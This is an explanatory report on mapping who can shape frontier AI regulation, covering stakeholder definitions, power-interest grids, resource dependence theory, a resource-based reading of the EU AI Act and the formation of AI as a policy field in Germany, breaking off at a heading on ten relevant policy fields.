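# Mapping who can shape frontier AI regulation: resources, policy fields and informal power

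## What a stakeholder map is and what it is for

A stakeholder map is a list of the people and organisations that have some part in a decision, arranged to show how they differ. Writers on company strategy made the idea popular in the 1980s, and analysts of health policy, foreign aid and, more recently, artificial intelligence have borrowed it. The kind described here sorts actors by the resources they control and the policy fields in which they act. It helps answer questions such as who could change a rule on the release of frontier AI models.

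A simple version of the rule would bar companies from releasing a frontier model until an outside body had tested it for dangerous capabilities. A legislature would have to pass the rule, so legislators belong on the map. So do the agency that would write the details and the body that would run the tests. The companies that build the models belong there too, because they hold most of the evidence about what the models can do, and the agency would need it. The map may also need to include an adviser who has no vote or budget but whose opinion the minister wants before signing anything.

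There is no single standard method for drawing such a map, and its parts come from several disciplines. Management and health-policy writers developed ways to list and compare stakeholders. Political scientists studied resources and policy fields. Researchers in AI governance have catalogued the actors. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, sorts part of that research by key actors, by the levers each has over AI, and by the pathways through which others might influence how an actor uses its levers. The release rule is an invented example.

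### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems built on them. The models that qualify change quickly. GPT-4 was a frontier model when OpenAI released it in March 2023 but stopped being one long ago. A rule about frontier models therefore needs a test for which models it covers, and whoever sets the test has some power over the rule. The EU's AI Act of 2024 relies partly on a threshold of computing power used in training, which the European Commission can change without a new statute.

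Regulation covers more than statutes like the EU's AI Act. Agencies make binding rules under statutory powers, as the US Commerce Department did in October 2022 when it restricted exports of advanced chips to China. Standards bodies publish technical standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, which sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems. There are also codes of practice, such as the EU's 2025 code for general-purpose AI, which is voluntary but gives companies that sign it a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. Different people write each of these, so who could change a rule depends on what kind of rule it is.

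An actor is a person, organisation or public body that can act in a policy process, for example a senator. A stakeholder is anyone who can affect a decision or is affected by it. For example, a translator whose work a new model may replace has a stake in when the model comes out, but almost no influence on the date.

A resource is anything others need or want that an actor can grant or withhold, such as the computing power for training a model. Control is the share of a resource whose use an actor can decide, whether or not it owns the resource. For example, a developer that has reserved a data centre for two years controls much of the centre's computing power even if a cloud company owns the chips. A policy field, or policy domain, is a set of actors, institutions and rules organised around one kind of public problem. Export control is a policy field whose actors include licensing officials,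 chipmakers and trade lawyers. The boundary of a field has to be defined separately.

Formal power is power that a law, contract or office gives its holder, such as a president's power to veto a bill. Informal power also lets its holder influence a decision, but no rule or office grants it. For example, an adviser has informal power if a minister will not sign without first consulting that adviser.

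### Being affected, caring, and being able to change the outcome

Definitions usually start from R. Edward Freeman's *Strategic Management* (1984), which counts as a stakeholder any group or individual that can affect an organisation's pursuit of its objectives or is affected by that pursuit. The definition has caused trouble ever since, because it puts a regulator in the same category as a bystander who is only affected.

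In *Stakeholder Identification and Analysis Techniques*, Bryson (2004) compares several later definitions. Colin Eden and Fran Ackermann include only people or small groups with the power to change an organisation's future. Bryson also includes the nominally powerless, and he advises public bodies to start with a broad definition because democratic government has to give weight to the interests of the powerless. A broad definition also seems the better starting point for working out who can change a rule. The narrow one looks more apt, but using it requires already knowing who has power, which is what the map is meant to show. It then seems best to keep three questions separate: whom would the rule affect, who cares about it, and who can change it?

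Many maps answer only one of these. ForHumanity's *Identifying and Engaging with Stakeholders for an AI (AAA) System Project*, a draft guide for teams building AI systems, counts society and the environment as stakeholders. One of its diagrams is an "onion" with the AI company at the centre, the programmers and product managers in the innermost ring, executives in the next, and customers and regulators further out. The guide notes that a system may affect people who have little or no influence over its design. The diagram suits a project team but would mislead if used for the release rule, because distance from the programmers has little to do with power over a legislature.

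An older example from health policy keeps the questions apart. Varvasovszky and Brugha (2000), in *Stakeholder analysis*, drew on Varvasovszky's study of alcohol policy in Hungary, which turned up almost 30 stakeholders. They gave separate columns to an organisation's interest in a national alcohol policy, its influence, its position, and the impact the policy would have on it. Four of the organisations came out like this:

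| Organisation | Interest | Influence | Position | Impact on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Institute of Alcohol | High | Low | Supportive | High |
| National Public Health Institute | Low to medium | Medium | Not mobilised | Low to medium |
| Transport and road safety police | Medium | Medium to high | Supportive | Medium |
| Association of Spirit Producers | Low | High | Opposed | High |

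The institute that cared most had the least influence. The spirit producers' low score for interest looks odd for a lobby group with sales at stake, and another analyst might have scored it differently. Varvasovszky and Brugha treat such scores as provisional judgements. Scoring interest and influence separately at least lets a reader see which judgement to dispute, whereas a single column headed "importance" would have hidden it.

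### Older tools, and why "high power" needs a source

The power-interest grid is the tool most people meet first. The Open University's *Power versus interest* gives its other common name, Mendelow's matrix, after a work of 1991. In the version that Bryson takes from Eden and Ackermann, one axis shows interest and the other power, each from low to high, which makes four cells. Players have both power and interest, subjects have interest but little power, context setters have power but little direct interest, and the crowd has little of either. For the release rule, a committee chair who has never thought about AI would be a context setter, and a small campaign group would probably be a subject.

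In 1997, Mitchell, Agle and Wood proposed a different tool, a model of salience, or how much priority managers give to a stakeholder's claims. It uses three attributes: power, legitimacy (whether others see the claim as proper) and urgency (whether it calls for attention now). A stakeholder with all three is "definitive" and gets attention first. One with power alone is "dormant", and one with a legitimate and urgent claim but no power is "dependent", since it needs a stronger ally. Among the groups the grid calls subjects, the model can distinguish those whose claims others accept as proper from those whose claims others dismiss, because it includes legitimacy and the grid does not. Urgency helps predict who will make an effort, but it is much less useful for predicting whose effort would succeed.

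Both tools take power as given. Bryson describes a planning team filling in the grid by writing names on sticky labels, putting them on a wall chart and moving them until everyone is satisfied. A label in the "high power" half therefore records what the team agreed on. The team may well be right, but outsiders have no evidence to check, and the team can't tell when its answer has gone out of date.

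Bryson's remedy, adapted from Eden and Ackermann, is a second diagram for each stakeholder that lists the bases of its power. These are either means of support, such as money and votes, or sanctions, such as regulatory authority or a vote of no confidence. Arrows show how one base helps to secure another. For instance, money can help to win votes, and votes can bring regulatory authority.

The Hungarian case shows why the extra work is useful. Varvasovszky and Brugha expected the Association of Spirit Producers to lose influence because its most prominent leader, a member of parliament, was seriously ill and its routes to other politicians were closing. They expected the road safety police to lose influence too, along with a seat on an influential parliamentary committee. They expected the National Public Health Institute to gain influence because parliament had given it a formal mandate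 to draft strategies and money for the work, and its incoming director had good personal relations with people in government. A grid drawn a month earlier would have shown that the producers were powerful, but not that their power was fragile because it depended heavily on one person.

The source of an actor's power also limits what the actor can do with it. A grid for the release rule might place both a chipmaker and a committee chair in the "high power" half. The chair can keep the bill off the agenda but cannot make a testing laboratory work without hardware. The chipmaker can help or hinder the laboratory but has no vote on the bill.

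### The steps of a resource-and-field map

A map by resources and fields makes the source of power part of the record from the start. In outline it takes six steps.

1. Set the decision. "Who has power over AI?" is too loose to answer; the analyst needs a particular rule, the body that will decide on it and a rough date. It helps to take the rule apart. Varvasovszky split alcohol policy into production, availability, prices, the drinking age, drink-driving, advertising, prevention and treatment, and used the parts to find the relevant organisations. The release rule splits into which models it covers, who tests them, what result blocks a release, and what happens to a company that ignores it.

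2. List the actors. In Hungary each interview ended with a request to name everyone else who had, or could have, considerable influence, a technique known as snowballing. The analyst also has to choose the unit. Varvasovszky and Brugha would treat a health ministry as one actor in a study of road injuries, and as several in a study of decentralising health services, where its divisions want different things. An AI company whose policy staff and safety researchers disagree may need the same treatment.

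3. Code the resources. For each actor, the analyst writes down what it can grant or withhold that matters to this decision, and how much of that it controls. Theories of resource dependence explain why this should translate into power.

4. Code the fields. The release rule might touch product safety, national security and competition at once, and an actor with standing in one of these may be a stranger in the others.

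5. Estimate influence from the two sets of codes. Explicit criteria reduce the analyst's bias, as Varvasovszky and Brugha note, though the estimates stay open to revision.

6. Check for omissions. Bryson makes this a fixed part of the process: after a first group has drawn up its list, its members consider who is missing from the meeting and should come to the next one.

In practice, the order is less strict. Important actors may emerge late in a complicated policy dispute, and the analyst has to revisit the earlier codes each time one does. Varvasovszky and Brugha warn in particular against settling on a short list of names too early.

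### Who uses the maps, and which gaps matter to them

Researchers use a stakeholder map to choose whom to interview. If they want to explain how a rule came about, the worst omission is someone who knows how the decision was made, even if that person had little power, perhaps the junior official who drafted the clause. The researcher loses that person's evidence, and the omission is hard to spot afterwards because the other interviewees can still give a coherent account.

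Officials use maps to plan consultations. Bryson gives them a matrix with five levels of participation: informing people, consulting them, involving them, collaborating with them and letting them decide. The official fills in names at each level. Leaving out people whom a rule would affect is a serious failure in a consultation, even if they could never have stopped the rule. A University of Birmingham guide to managing change in social care warns that the power-interest grid directs most of the effort towards the powerful, so the people a change affects most may be neglected. Ignoring stakeholders is a practical mistake as well as a moral one. Bryson cites Paul Nutt's analysis of 400 strategic decisions, half of which failed or were only partly implemented, largely because the decision makers had ignored the interests and knowledge of key stakeholders.

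Advocates need to know whom to approach, and they have little time. They can afford to leave out a sympathetic group with no influence, but missing someone who can block the rule could seriously harm their campaign. So could missing a broker, an actor who connects people or groups that otherwise have little contact. An advocate's map also becomes outdated sooner, since a resignation or an election can invalidate it.

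Varvasovszky and Brugha observe that policy analysts may come to favour particular outcomes while studying a dispute, and so become stakeholders themselves. A map that a company or campaign group paid for may still be accurate, but it helps to know which omissions its makers had reason to worry about.

### "Stakeholder" as an elastic word

Official documents often use the word "stakeholder" without mapping who the stakeholders are. In *Who's at stake?*, Taylor, Vollmer and colleagues (2025) collected 194 documents on technology policy that UK government bodies published between 2017 and the beginning of 2023, covering data, AI and online platforms. The word appeared in 141 of them, and 81% of those used it at least once without a qualifier. The unqualified form appeared 703 times, compared with 109 to 146 times for each qualified form, such as "key stakeholders" or "other stakeholders". Fewer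 than half of the 141 documents mentioned a specific type of stakeholder.

Taylor and colleagues argue that the word "stakeholder" can be used to give people power or withhold it from them. They draw on the philosopher Judith Butler's idea that naming people can help to create the role they then occupy. When a department writes that it met "industry stakeholders", it treats industry as a party with a right to take part. When it promises to engage "diverse stakeholders" later, it commits to nobody in particular but may still give readers the impression of an open process. Officials also assign the role on other people's behalf. Well-connected organisations can claim a stake for themselves, while the people most exposed to a technology often depend on a charity or an academic to speak for them.

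Taylor and colleagues also classified the sources cited in all 194 documents to see whose views the documents drew on. Other UK government publications received 50.4% of the citations, industry 15%, academia 13%, the media 8%, civil society 7%, and foreign governments and international bodies 6%. The share going to outside sources tended to shrink as policy became more definite. Government sources made up 58% of citations in the National AI Strategy and 79% in the following year's action plan. This suggests that outsiders have the best chance of influencing policy early, while officials are still doing background research.

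But citations are a rough measure of influence. A department may cite its own earlier papers to keep its policy consistent, and a lobbyist who settles a point by phone leaves nothing to cite. Taylor and colleagues also left out parliamentary committee minutes and consultation submissions, so they could not trace how much of what each group asked for ended up in policy. Their evidence that the word is vague is much stronger than their evidence about who influenced policy.

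They advise policymakers to stop using the word "stakeholder" and to name the groups they mean. The reports of the Children's Commissioner for England, which were among those that drew most on civil society, never used the word and referred to children and parents instead. For a map of the release rule, this advice means replacing an entry such as "industry stakeholders" with the names of the model developers, cloud companies and chipmakers concerned, which control different resources and may want different rules.

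## Sorting actors by the resources they control

A map of resources rests on the theory that people who need something tend to give way to whoever can grant or withhold it. Sociologists developed this theory of power in the 1960s and 1970s to explain small groups and companies, and political scientists later applied similar ideas to regulation. The theory affects what an analyst should write in each entry of the map, and it explains why an actor can hold a lot of a resource and still have very little influence.

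### Why control of a resource gives power

In *Power-Dependence Relations*, Emerson (1962) defined actor A's power over actor B as the amount of B's resistance that A could overcome. He traced this power to B's dependence on A and set the two equal, writing P_ab = D_ba. B depends on A more when B cares more about a goal that A can help or hinder, and less when B can reach that goal without A and with little sacrifice.

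Under the release rule from the previous section, the agency in charge needs test results. It depends heavily on the developer if only the developer can run the tests, but much less if a public laboratory can run them too, even though nothing about the developer has changed.

Dependence is usually mutual. The developer needs the agency's approval before it can sell the model. Emerson argued that when two actors depend on each other equally, each can still exert a great deal of control over the other. He called any difference in their dependence the power advantage. A map that recorded only this difference would not distinguish two actors who could each ruin the other from two who barely deal with each other.

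Emerson was criticising studies that asked who held power in a town and then ranked the names. The same person may dominate one neighbour and defer to another, so "X has power" means little unless one adds over whom. He also left possessions such as wealth out of his general theory because their value varies from one relation to the next. This is a problem for a map that lists possessions, and the best solution is probably to record who needs each resource and for what. For example, "Company X: computing power, which the testing laboratory needs for its evaluations" is a better entry than "Company X: computing power". If the analyst can't say who needs the resource and for what, it probably gives the company no power over this decision.

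The weaker side can also change the relation. Emerson listed four ways to do so, and all four are open to an agency that depends on a developer for information:

- It can need the information less, perhaps by writing a rule that turns on the computing power used in training.
- It can find another source, such as its own laboratory.
- It can give the developer a stronger reason to want what the agency offers, for example a mark of approval that customers respect.
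- It can join with agencies in other countries, so that the developer has no large market left in which to avoid the tests.

Which of these an agency will choose depends on the case, and Emerson did not claim that his theory could settle it.

*The External Control of Organizations* (Pfeffer and Salancik, 1978) used similar ideas to build a theory of organisations, now called resource dependence theory. Ozan Jaquette's lecture notes, *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson’s Theory of Power*, explain that under this theory one organisation depends on another for a resource when the resource is important, the supplier has discretion over it, and there are few alternatives. Emerson's definition does not include discretion as a separate condition. Jaquette illustrates it with electricity, which every organisation needs but which a power company cannot simply refuse to sell.

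Nienhüser (2008), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, explains that a resource may be a tiny part of an organisation's costs and still be critical if the organisation could not function without it. A testing laboratory, for example, might spend far less on early access to an unreleased model than on salaries, but it could not test anything before release without that access.

Nienhüser reviewed the evidence for resource dependence theory and judged the theory well confirmed. Davis and Cobb (2009), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, were more critical of the early studies, which used data on whole industries and so could not show how individual firms behaved. Pfeffer and Salancik had reported a pattern in how often competitors shared directors, although US law has barred competitors from doing so since 1914. The pattern probably appeared because the industry categories were too broad; one grouped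 drug companies with makers of soap and paint. Wry et al. (2013), in *More than a Metaphor*, addressed the criticism that resource dependence had become little more than an appealing metaphor.

Most of these studies concern mergers, alliances and boards of directors, so they are only indirect evidence about who can change a regulation. Nienhüser also notes that Pfeffer and Salancik described how a dependent organisation might respond to pressure, for instance by complying, hiding information or finding another supplier, but did not systematically explain when it would choose each response. A resource map is therefore better evidence that an actor can apply pressure than that the pressure will work.

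### From firms to regulation

R. A. W. Rhodes, who studied relations between central and local government in Britain in the 1980s, used a list of five resources suited to government: authority, money, legitimacy, information and organisation. He applied it to policy networks, groups of organisations that depend on one another to make or carry out policy. For example, a ministry may have the legal authority and money for a housing programme but still need local councils' staff and knowledge to run it.

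In 1989, Leigh Hancher and Michael Moran proposed the related idea of a "regulatory space" that ministries, agencies, large companies, unions and campaign groups all occupy, each with some of the resources that regulation requires. Colin Scott developed the idea in *Analysing Regulatory Space* (2001), challenging the orthodox belief in regulation by command from above. He made the point more broadly in *Regulation in the Age of Governance*, which describes the resources for exercising power as dispersed among state, non-state and supranational actors.

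If they are right, a search for who holds power should go beyond the statute. An agency may have full legal power over a company and still know much less than the company does about its products. When a new law takes effect, companies, standards bodies and older agencies usually already have their own habits, contacts and sources of information.

### Kutscher's reading of the AI Act

The most direct application of this approach to AI is *The EU AI Act* (Kutscher, 2025), by Sabrina Kutscher, a doctoral researcher at Tilburg University. She asked what would happen when the Act entered a space that other actors already occupied. She went through the whole Act, listed every actor it mentions within her scope, and recorded what each could do. She then used other research to add resources that the Act does not confer.

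She sorted the resources into two classes. Legal competencies are powers that come from legislation, such as the power to investigate or set penalties. Extra-legal capacities include expertise, money and legitimacy. Her analysis covers "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category that carries most of the Act's obligations and includes some systems used in areas such as employment. She left out general-purpose AI models and regulatory sandboxes, which let companies test systems under supervision.

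Kutscher also separated traditional actors from new ones. The traditional actors include the EU's main institutions, the member states, the courts, data protection authorities, standards organisations and bodies that protect fundamental rights. Four of the new actors work at EU level:

- the AI Board, which has one representative from each member state;
- the AI Office, which sits inside the European Commission;
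- the Advisory Forum, whose members come from industry, civil society and academia;
- the Scientific Panel of independent experts.

Each country must also name a market surveillance authority, which enforces the rules, and a notifying authority, which approves private firms, called notified bodies, to assess high-risk systems. Kutscher acknowledges that the distinction between old and new actors is not always clear, because a country may assign market surveillance to its existing data protection authority.

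Kutscher found that the European Commission holds much of the legal power to make rules under the EU AI Act. It issues guidelines on what counts as an AI system, can amend several of the Act's annexes, and chooses the members of the Scientific Panel and the non-permanent members of the Advisory Forum. She calls two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, quasi-rule-makers because the law presumes that a company complies if it follows their harmonised standards.

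To enforce the rules, market surveillance authorities can demand documents and source code, order a company to fix a system, or take the system off the market. Member states decide much of how penalties work. But private actors do a good deal of the earlier checking. Developers make the first judgement about whether their own system is high-risk, and either they or a notified body then assesses whether it meets the requirements.

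Kutscher examines expertise, organisation and money as extra-legal capacities. Large AI providers know much more about their technology than governments do, which helps them when they advise officials, negotiate or sit on standards committees. Organisation matters for notified bodies, since she expects only a small number of consultancy firms to meet the entry requirements. The Commission strengthened its organisation by housing the AI Office internally. Money can pay for expertise, organisation and lobbying. Kutscher's account of lobbying relies partly on Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that says large technology companies and start-ups such as Mistral AI won lighter obligations. The group knows the subject well but is a party to the dispute.

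Kutscher's last step was to look for linkages, connections between actors that may have no basis in law. Equality bodies, for example, may need to work with data protection authorities to find out how an employer's system treats applicants. The Advisory Forum could introduce campaigners to engineers and officials they would not usually meet. She is cautious about how much this will help, since the Forum can only advise and the full text of the standards costs money.

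She concludes that new legislation will not necessarily change who has power. Large technology companies held many of the regulatory resources before the Act, and she thinks the Act still reflects their dominance. Non-commercial groups have less money, less organisation and, most importantly, less expertise. She recommends funding to help NGOs and research institutes become notified bodies, and more pressure on standards organisations to broaden participation.

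The legal half of Kutscher's study is the stronger one, because a reader can check each power against an article of the Act. The other half covers only three capacities and doesn't measure how much of each an actor holds, so the conclusion about dominance is plausible but not measured. Since the study, an amending regulation in 2026 has revised the schedule for several of the high-risk obligations, as Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) note in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*.

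### Extending the coding to frontier models

Kutscher excludes general-purpose AI, so her analysis leaves out the part of the Act that matters most for frontier models. The table below applies her two classes to that part. It is this report's own extension of her work, based on the legal text and the public history of the code of practice.

The EU AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it, give information to companies that build on it, and have a copyright policy, with some exceptions for open-source models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps).

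| Actor | Legal competencies | Extra-legal capacities |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office, acting for the Commission | Request documents, evaluate models, require changes | Technical staff, ability to bring companies and experts together |
| Providers of models | Choose whether to sign the code or show compliance another way | Detailed knowledge of the models, engineers, money |
| Scientific Panel | Send a formal alert about a model that may pose a systemic risk | Independent expertise, scientific reputation |
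| Experts who chaired the drafting of the code | No power to adopt it | Technical judgement, control over successive drafts |
| National market surveillance authorities | Ask the Commission to use its powers over a model | Knowledge of how companies use models locally |

Kutscher expects national authorities to do much of the enforcement for high-risk systems. For general-purpose models, the Commission has the main enforcement powers, and national authorities mostly have to ask it to act. Notified bodies have no role for these models, because the Act does not require outside certification of them. The people who drafted the code of practice have some of the influence that standards organisations have over high-risk systems, at least until harmonised standards for general-purpose models exist.

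Providers look powerful in the third column and fairly weak in the second. A company can refuse to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025, but it still has to comply with the Act. Its refusal makes the code somewhat less legitimate but doesn't reduce the AI Office's legal power. Withholding information would be more serious, which is presumably why the Act gives the Office a right to demand it. But that right is only useful if the Office's staff can understand the documents they receive. Prabhakar and colleagues argue more generally that a state needs its own technical expertise to govern AI, and that one relying on imported hardware and foreign cloud companies is more constrained.

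### A resource table for frontier AI

A table for frontier AI needs rows beyond Rhodes's five resources, because computing power and access to models don't fit neatly into any of them. It also needs an indicator for each resource, so that different analysts are more likely to agree on who holds it.

Computing power is the easiest resource to count. Prabhakar and colleagues report that Japan's public ABCI 3.0 system has 6,128 Nvidia H200 chips, and that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used 2.788 million chip-hours for its V3 model of December 2024. ABCI could supply that many chip-hours in about 19 days if it did nothing else, ignoring differences between the chips. V3 is now well behind the frontier, but this suggests that a public body with such a machine could do serious technical work of its own. Access matters as much as the total, however, and the chip count does not show whether a regulator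 could use the machine.

Talent is much harder to count. Prabhakar and colleagues do not combine national estimates because their sources define AI jobs differently. Political spending is better documented, though the records are scattered. Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl estimated in 2025 that the digital industry spent €151 million a year on lobbying the EU. In the United States, Leading the Future, a political committee with industry backers, favours light regulation of AI and said it raised $125 million in 2025. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports stronger rules.

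Surveys are about the best available evidence on public attention and legitimacy. In 2025, the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries about AI, including how much they had heard about it and how far they trusted the EU to regulate it.

| Resource | Typical holders | Indicator | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Chip designers, cloud companies, some governments | Chips whose use the actor can decide | 6,128 H200 chips in ABCI 3.0 (2025) |
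| Capital | Technology companies, investors, governments | Investment in AI | $252.3 billion in corporate investment worldwide (2024) |
| Talent | Developers, universities, testing bodies | Specialists on staff | No comparable total; Singapore aims for 15,000 AI practitioners by 2028 |
| Data | Publishers, online platforms, public bodies | Price of a licence or settlement | $1.5 billion, Anthropic's settlement with book authors (2025) |
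| Model access | Developers | Time until a substitute exists | Leading Chinese models three to eight months behind the best closed US models (mid-2026) |
| Technical information | Developers, testing bodies | Duty to disclose | Two weeks to notify the Commission after a model meets the 10^25 threshold |
| Legal authority | Legislatures, agencies, courts | Powers and maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for model providers in the EU |
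| Votes | Legislators, national governments | Votes needed to pass or block | Usually 15 of 27 EU states with 65% of the population, in the Council |
| Campaign and lobbying money | Companies, wealthy donors, interest groups | Declared or estimated spending | $125 million raised by Leading the Future (2025); €151 million a year on EU lobbying (2025) |
| Legitimacy | Elected bodies, courts, charities, scientists | Public trust | Median of 53% trust the EU to regulate AI (2025) |
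| Public attention | News media, online platforms, campaigners | Share of people following the subject | Median of 34% had heard a lot about AI (2025) |

The figures for capital, the gap between Chinese and US models, and talent come from Prabhakar and colleagues. The capital figure is dated because spending has risen a great deal since 2024. The rows can't be added together, and several give little information about any one actor. The table shows what kind of number to look for, and an analyst working on a particular rule would replace the global totals with the holdings of the actors on the map.

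Some indicators measure dependence more directly than others. The gap of three to eight months is useful because it shows how far behind the alternatives are. A testing body that could use a somewhat weaker model depends less on the leading US developers, at least for research on methods. But it depends on them completely if it has to test a particular model before release.

### Turning money and chips into influence over rules

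The first five rows list resources used mainly to build AI, and the last five list resources used mainly to change rules. Technical information belongs to both groups. The distinction matters because many informal lists of "powerful AI actors" name those who can build the best systems, and a company that builds excellent models may still be poor at getting laws changed.

Actors can turn the resources they use to build AI into political resources. They can spend money on lobbyists, lawyers and campaigns, or on a place in the standards bodies that write technical rules. Kutscher reports that membership and voting power in these bodies often depend on how much a member contributes to the budget, and that some multinational companies can hold several memberships.

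Actors can also gain influence through what they know. A legislature that wants to set a sensible threshold for dangerous models has to ask someone what current models can do, and the people who know best often work for the developers. In the release rule, a developer's engineers might shape the list of required tests without any pressure or bad faith, simply because few others could say which tests were practical.

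Economic importance can also give a company political influence. Davis and Cobb describe a large property company in Michigan that asked the state legislature for help when it faced an unwanted takeover by a rival from another state. The legislature passed a law that stopped the takeover, supposedly to protect local jobs. The managers, whose own jobs were among those protected, had used the company's importance as an employer to get the law passed.

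The conversion can run in the other direction, since a government with legal authority can grant permits for data centres, buy AI services or pay for public computing power. Prabhakar and colleagues note that a government with substantial public computing power can support independent testing directly, which would reduce its dependence on developers for the release rule.

Actors often fail to convert resources into influence, and the reasons matter for coding. Sometimes the decision maker blocks them. The Commission left ETSI out of its request for standards under the AI Act. ETSI is one of the three official European standards organisations, and companies can gain more influence there through financial contributions than in the other two, CEN and CENELEC. Kutscher says the reason for the exclusion is unclear, but thinks the Commission may have wanted to correct an imbalance or to limit the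 influence of companies from outside Europe. Companies can still take part through many national standards bodies.

Actors in the same industry may also fund opposing sides. Anthropic and some of the backers of Leading the Future are all in the AI industry, but they have paid for groups that want different things. Adding their spending together as "industry influence" would produce a large total that didn't show which policies the money supported.

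Rule-making resources can also go unused. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), a report from a Brussels research centre on regulation, treats state control as requiring both the will and the ability to exercise it. Companies remain free to act when a government has strict laws but no capable staff, or has capable staff but has promised not to intervene. The report also argues that a concentrated industry is easier for a state to monitor but better able to capture the state. Amazon and Microsoft, both members of the centre, were among the organisations that supported the project, though the centre says they bear no responsibility for the contents. The argument is theoretical, but it suggests that an entry for legal authority should include a note on staff and political will.

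Power is harder to map when an actor does not have to turn its resources into influence deliberately. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (Herrera, 2026) draws on Susan Strange's idea of structural power, the capacity to set the conditions in which others act. Control over finance, cloud platforms or standards may give an actor this kind of power. Suppose officials drop a proposal for a public testing laboratory because the only suitable data centres belong to a company they would have to regulate. The company has affected regulation without asking for anything. Herrera does not test these concepts, so it is hard to say how common such cases are. A resource map can at least show where officials would need a resource that only one actor can supply.

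### Three tests for coding an entry

Once the analyst knows who needs a resource for the decision, three questions can help show how much power the resource gives. The first two closely match Pfeffer and Salancik's conditions, and the third separates control from ownership.

1. Can the actor withhold it? A legal duty to supply the resource, a contract or a prior sale can take away this option even if the actor seems to hold a great deal.

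2. Can others replace it? The analyst should count the time and cost of switching as well as the number of other suppliers.

3. Who decides its use? The owner, the user and the official who issues a permit may be three different people.

Nvidia, which designs many of the chips used for frontier AI, is a good test case because its power varies so much from one decision to another. It belongs on the map for the release rule because the testing laboratory needs computing power. When demand is high, Nvidia can withhold new chips to some extent by choosing whom to supply first, within the limits of its contracts and competition law. But the laboratory could rent chips from a cloud company, or adapt its software to run on processors from AMD or Google. Nvidia also has little control over how owners use the chips it has already sold. Its power over the testing laboratory is therefore low, or at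 most moderate in a severe shortage.

The answers are different for a developer that plans to train a much larger model next year. This developer may need tens of thousands of new chips by a fixed date, and switching suppliers could mean rewriting software and waiting for another company's production. Nvidia can therefore do it far more harm by delaying delivery. That power over the developer would matter for the release rule if Nvidia could persuade the developer to oppose the rule, but the analyst would need evidence that Nvidia wanted to and that the developer would listen.

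Nvidia may need an export licence to sell chips to China, and the same three tests apply to the US government, which controls the licence. Officials can withhold it, no other body can issue a valid one, and officials can attach conditions to its use. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip in China, and the company took a charge of about $4.5 billion for that quarter. Pfeffer and Salancik used American defence contractors as a case of external control by government. Nvidia's position is somewhat similar, although it sells most of its chips to private customers and depends on the licensing officials for only part of its business.

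The government also depends on Nvidia. Officials who write export rules need to know how fast a chip is, what buyers could use in its place and how soon a foreign rival might catch up, and Nvidia knows a lot about all three. Officials can get some of this information from other chipmakers, independent engineers and intelligence agencies. Nvidia's entry should therefore record its high dependence on the government for licences and, separately, the government's smaller dependence on Nvidia for information.

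## Sorting actors by policy field

The policy field entries on a map show where an actor can use its resources. For example, an official who licenses chip exports may be able to block a billion-dollar sale but have no say in a copyright case.

### What puts an actor in a field

In 1991, the sociologist Paul Burstein described policy domains as parts of the political system organised around substantive issues. This definition doesn't specify which actors belong to a domain. Edward Laumann and David Knoke had already proposed a membership rule in *The Organizational State* (1987), their study of US energy and health policy. Under their rule, an actor belongs to a domain if it is concerned with the domain's problems and the other participants have to take its preferences and actions into account.

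Suppose insurers refuse to cover companies that release untested models. Developers and the agency writing the release rule then have to plan around the insurers, so the insurers belong to the field even if no statute mentions them. A campaign group that everyone ignores doesn't belong, however strongly it feels about the rule. An advisory council named in the statute could also be outside the field if officials and companies both ignore its advice.

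The rule is somewhat circular, because an analyst has to know some of the participants before asking whom they take into account. Laumann and Knoke started from public records, such as congressional hearings and press coverage, and then interviewed the organisations they found. This works well for organisations that act in public, but it is probably less reliable for the early stages of a policy. Burstein noted that researchers knew quite a lot about how legislatures adopt proposals, but much less about how issues reach the agenda or proposals take shape.

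### How AI policy split off from digital policy in Germany

Fields can also divide. *Technologischer Wandel trifft Politikfeldwandel* (Goldmann 2022) traced the beginnings of AI policy in Germany during the 2017 to 2021 parliamentary term. Goldmann identified a field by four features proposed by Marian Döhler: government policies, institutions, a particular set of actors, and shared guiding ideas. A common test, whether a field has its own ministry, would have ruled AI out from the start. Döhler also suggested the word "segment" for a smaller unit inside a varied field. A segment has some features of its own, but the surrounding field still has most of the influence over it.

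At the federal level, Goldmann read the national AI strategy of November 2018, the earlier outline paper for it, and the governing parties' coalition agreement. For the 16 federal states, she read their digital and AI strategies, then searched the organisation charts of ministries and state chancelleries for units with "KI", the German abbreviation for AI, in their names. She then held 12 interviews in late 2020, five at federal level and seven in the states, with a total of 14 experts.

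She identified five main federal actors: the three ministries that led the work on the strategy, a temporary commission set up by parliament to study AI, and a temporary Data Ethics Commission that advised the government. The research ministry had funded computer science for decades and was considering wider support for AI by 2017. The economics ministry and then the labour ministry joined it as co-leaders. Some officials attributed the labour ministry's inclusion to AI's effect on jobs, others to the need to satisfy both coalition partners. The research ministry received €170 million under the strategy, the economics ministry €147 million and the labour ministry €74 million.

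The Data Ethics Commission is a good test of the membership rule because it was prominent, yet it's not obvious that the ministries had to take it into account. It proposed sorting AI systems into risk classes, but a government answer to parliament in early 2022 suggested that the ministries had made little use of the scheme.

Goldmann sorted the states into three groups. Seven had their own AI policy and a unit responsible for it, seven had put AI on the agenda without creating such a unit, and two had not treated it as a separate subject. The seven most active states placed AI within their existing arrangements for digital policy. They saw AI as something to invest in rather than regulate, and believed they were competing more with foreign countries than with each other.

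Goldmann concluded that AI was beginning to form a segment of digital policy. The evidence that this segment had a settled set of actors was the weakest, partly because both commissions were temporary. Her method was well suited to finding offices that call their work AI policy, because she counted something as AI policy when politicians or strategy papers used the term, and she interviewed people in bodies where AI already had a visible place. It would probably have missed an electricity regulator whose decisions affected AI. That hardly matters for a study of how a field forms, but it matters a lot for finding out who could delay a frontier model.

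### Ten fields that bear on frontier AI

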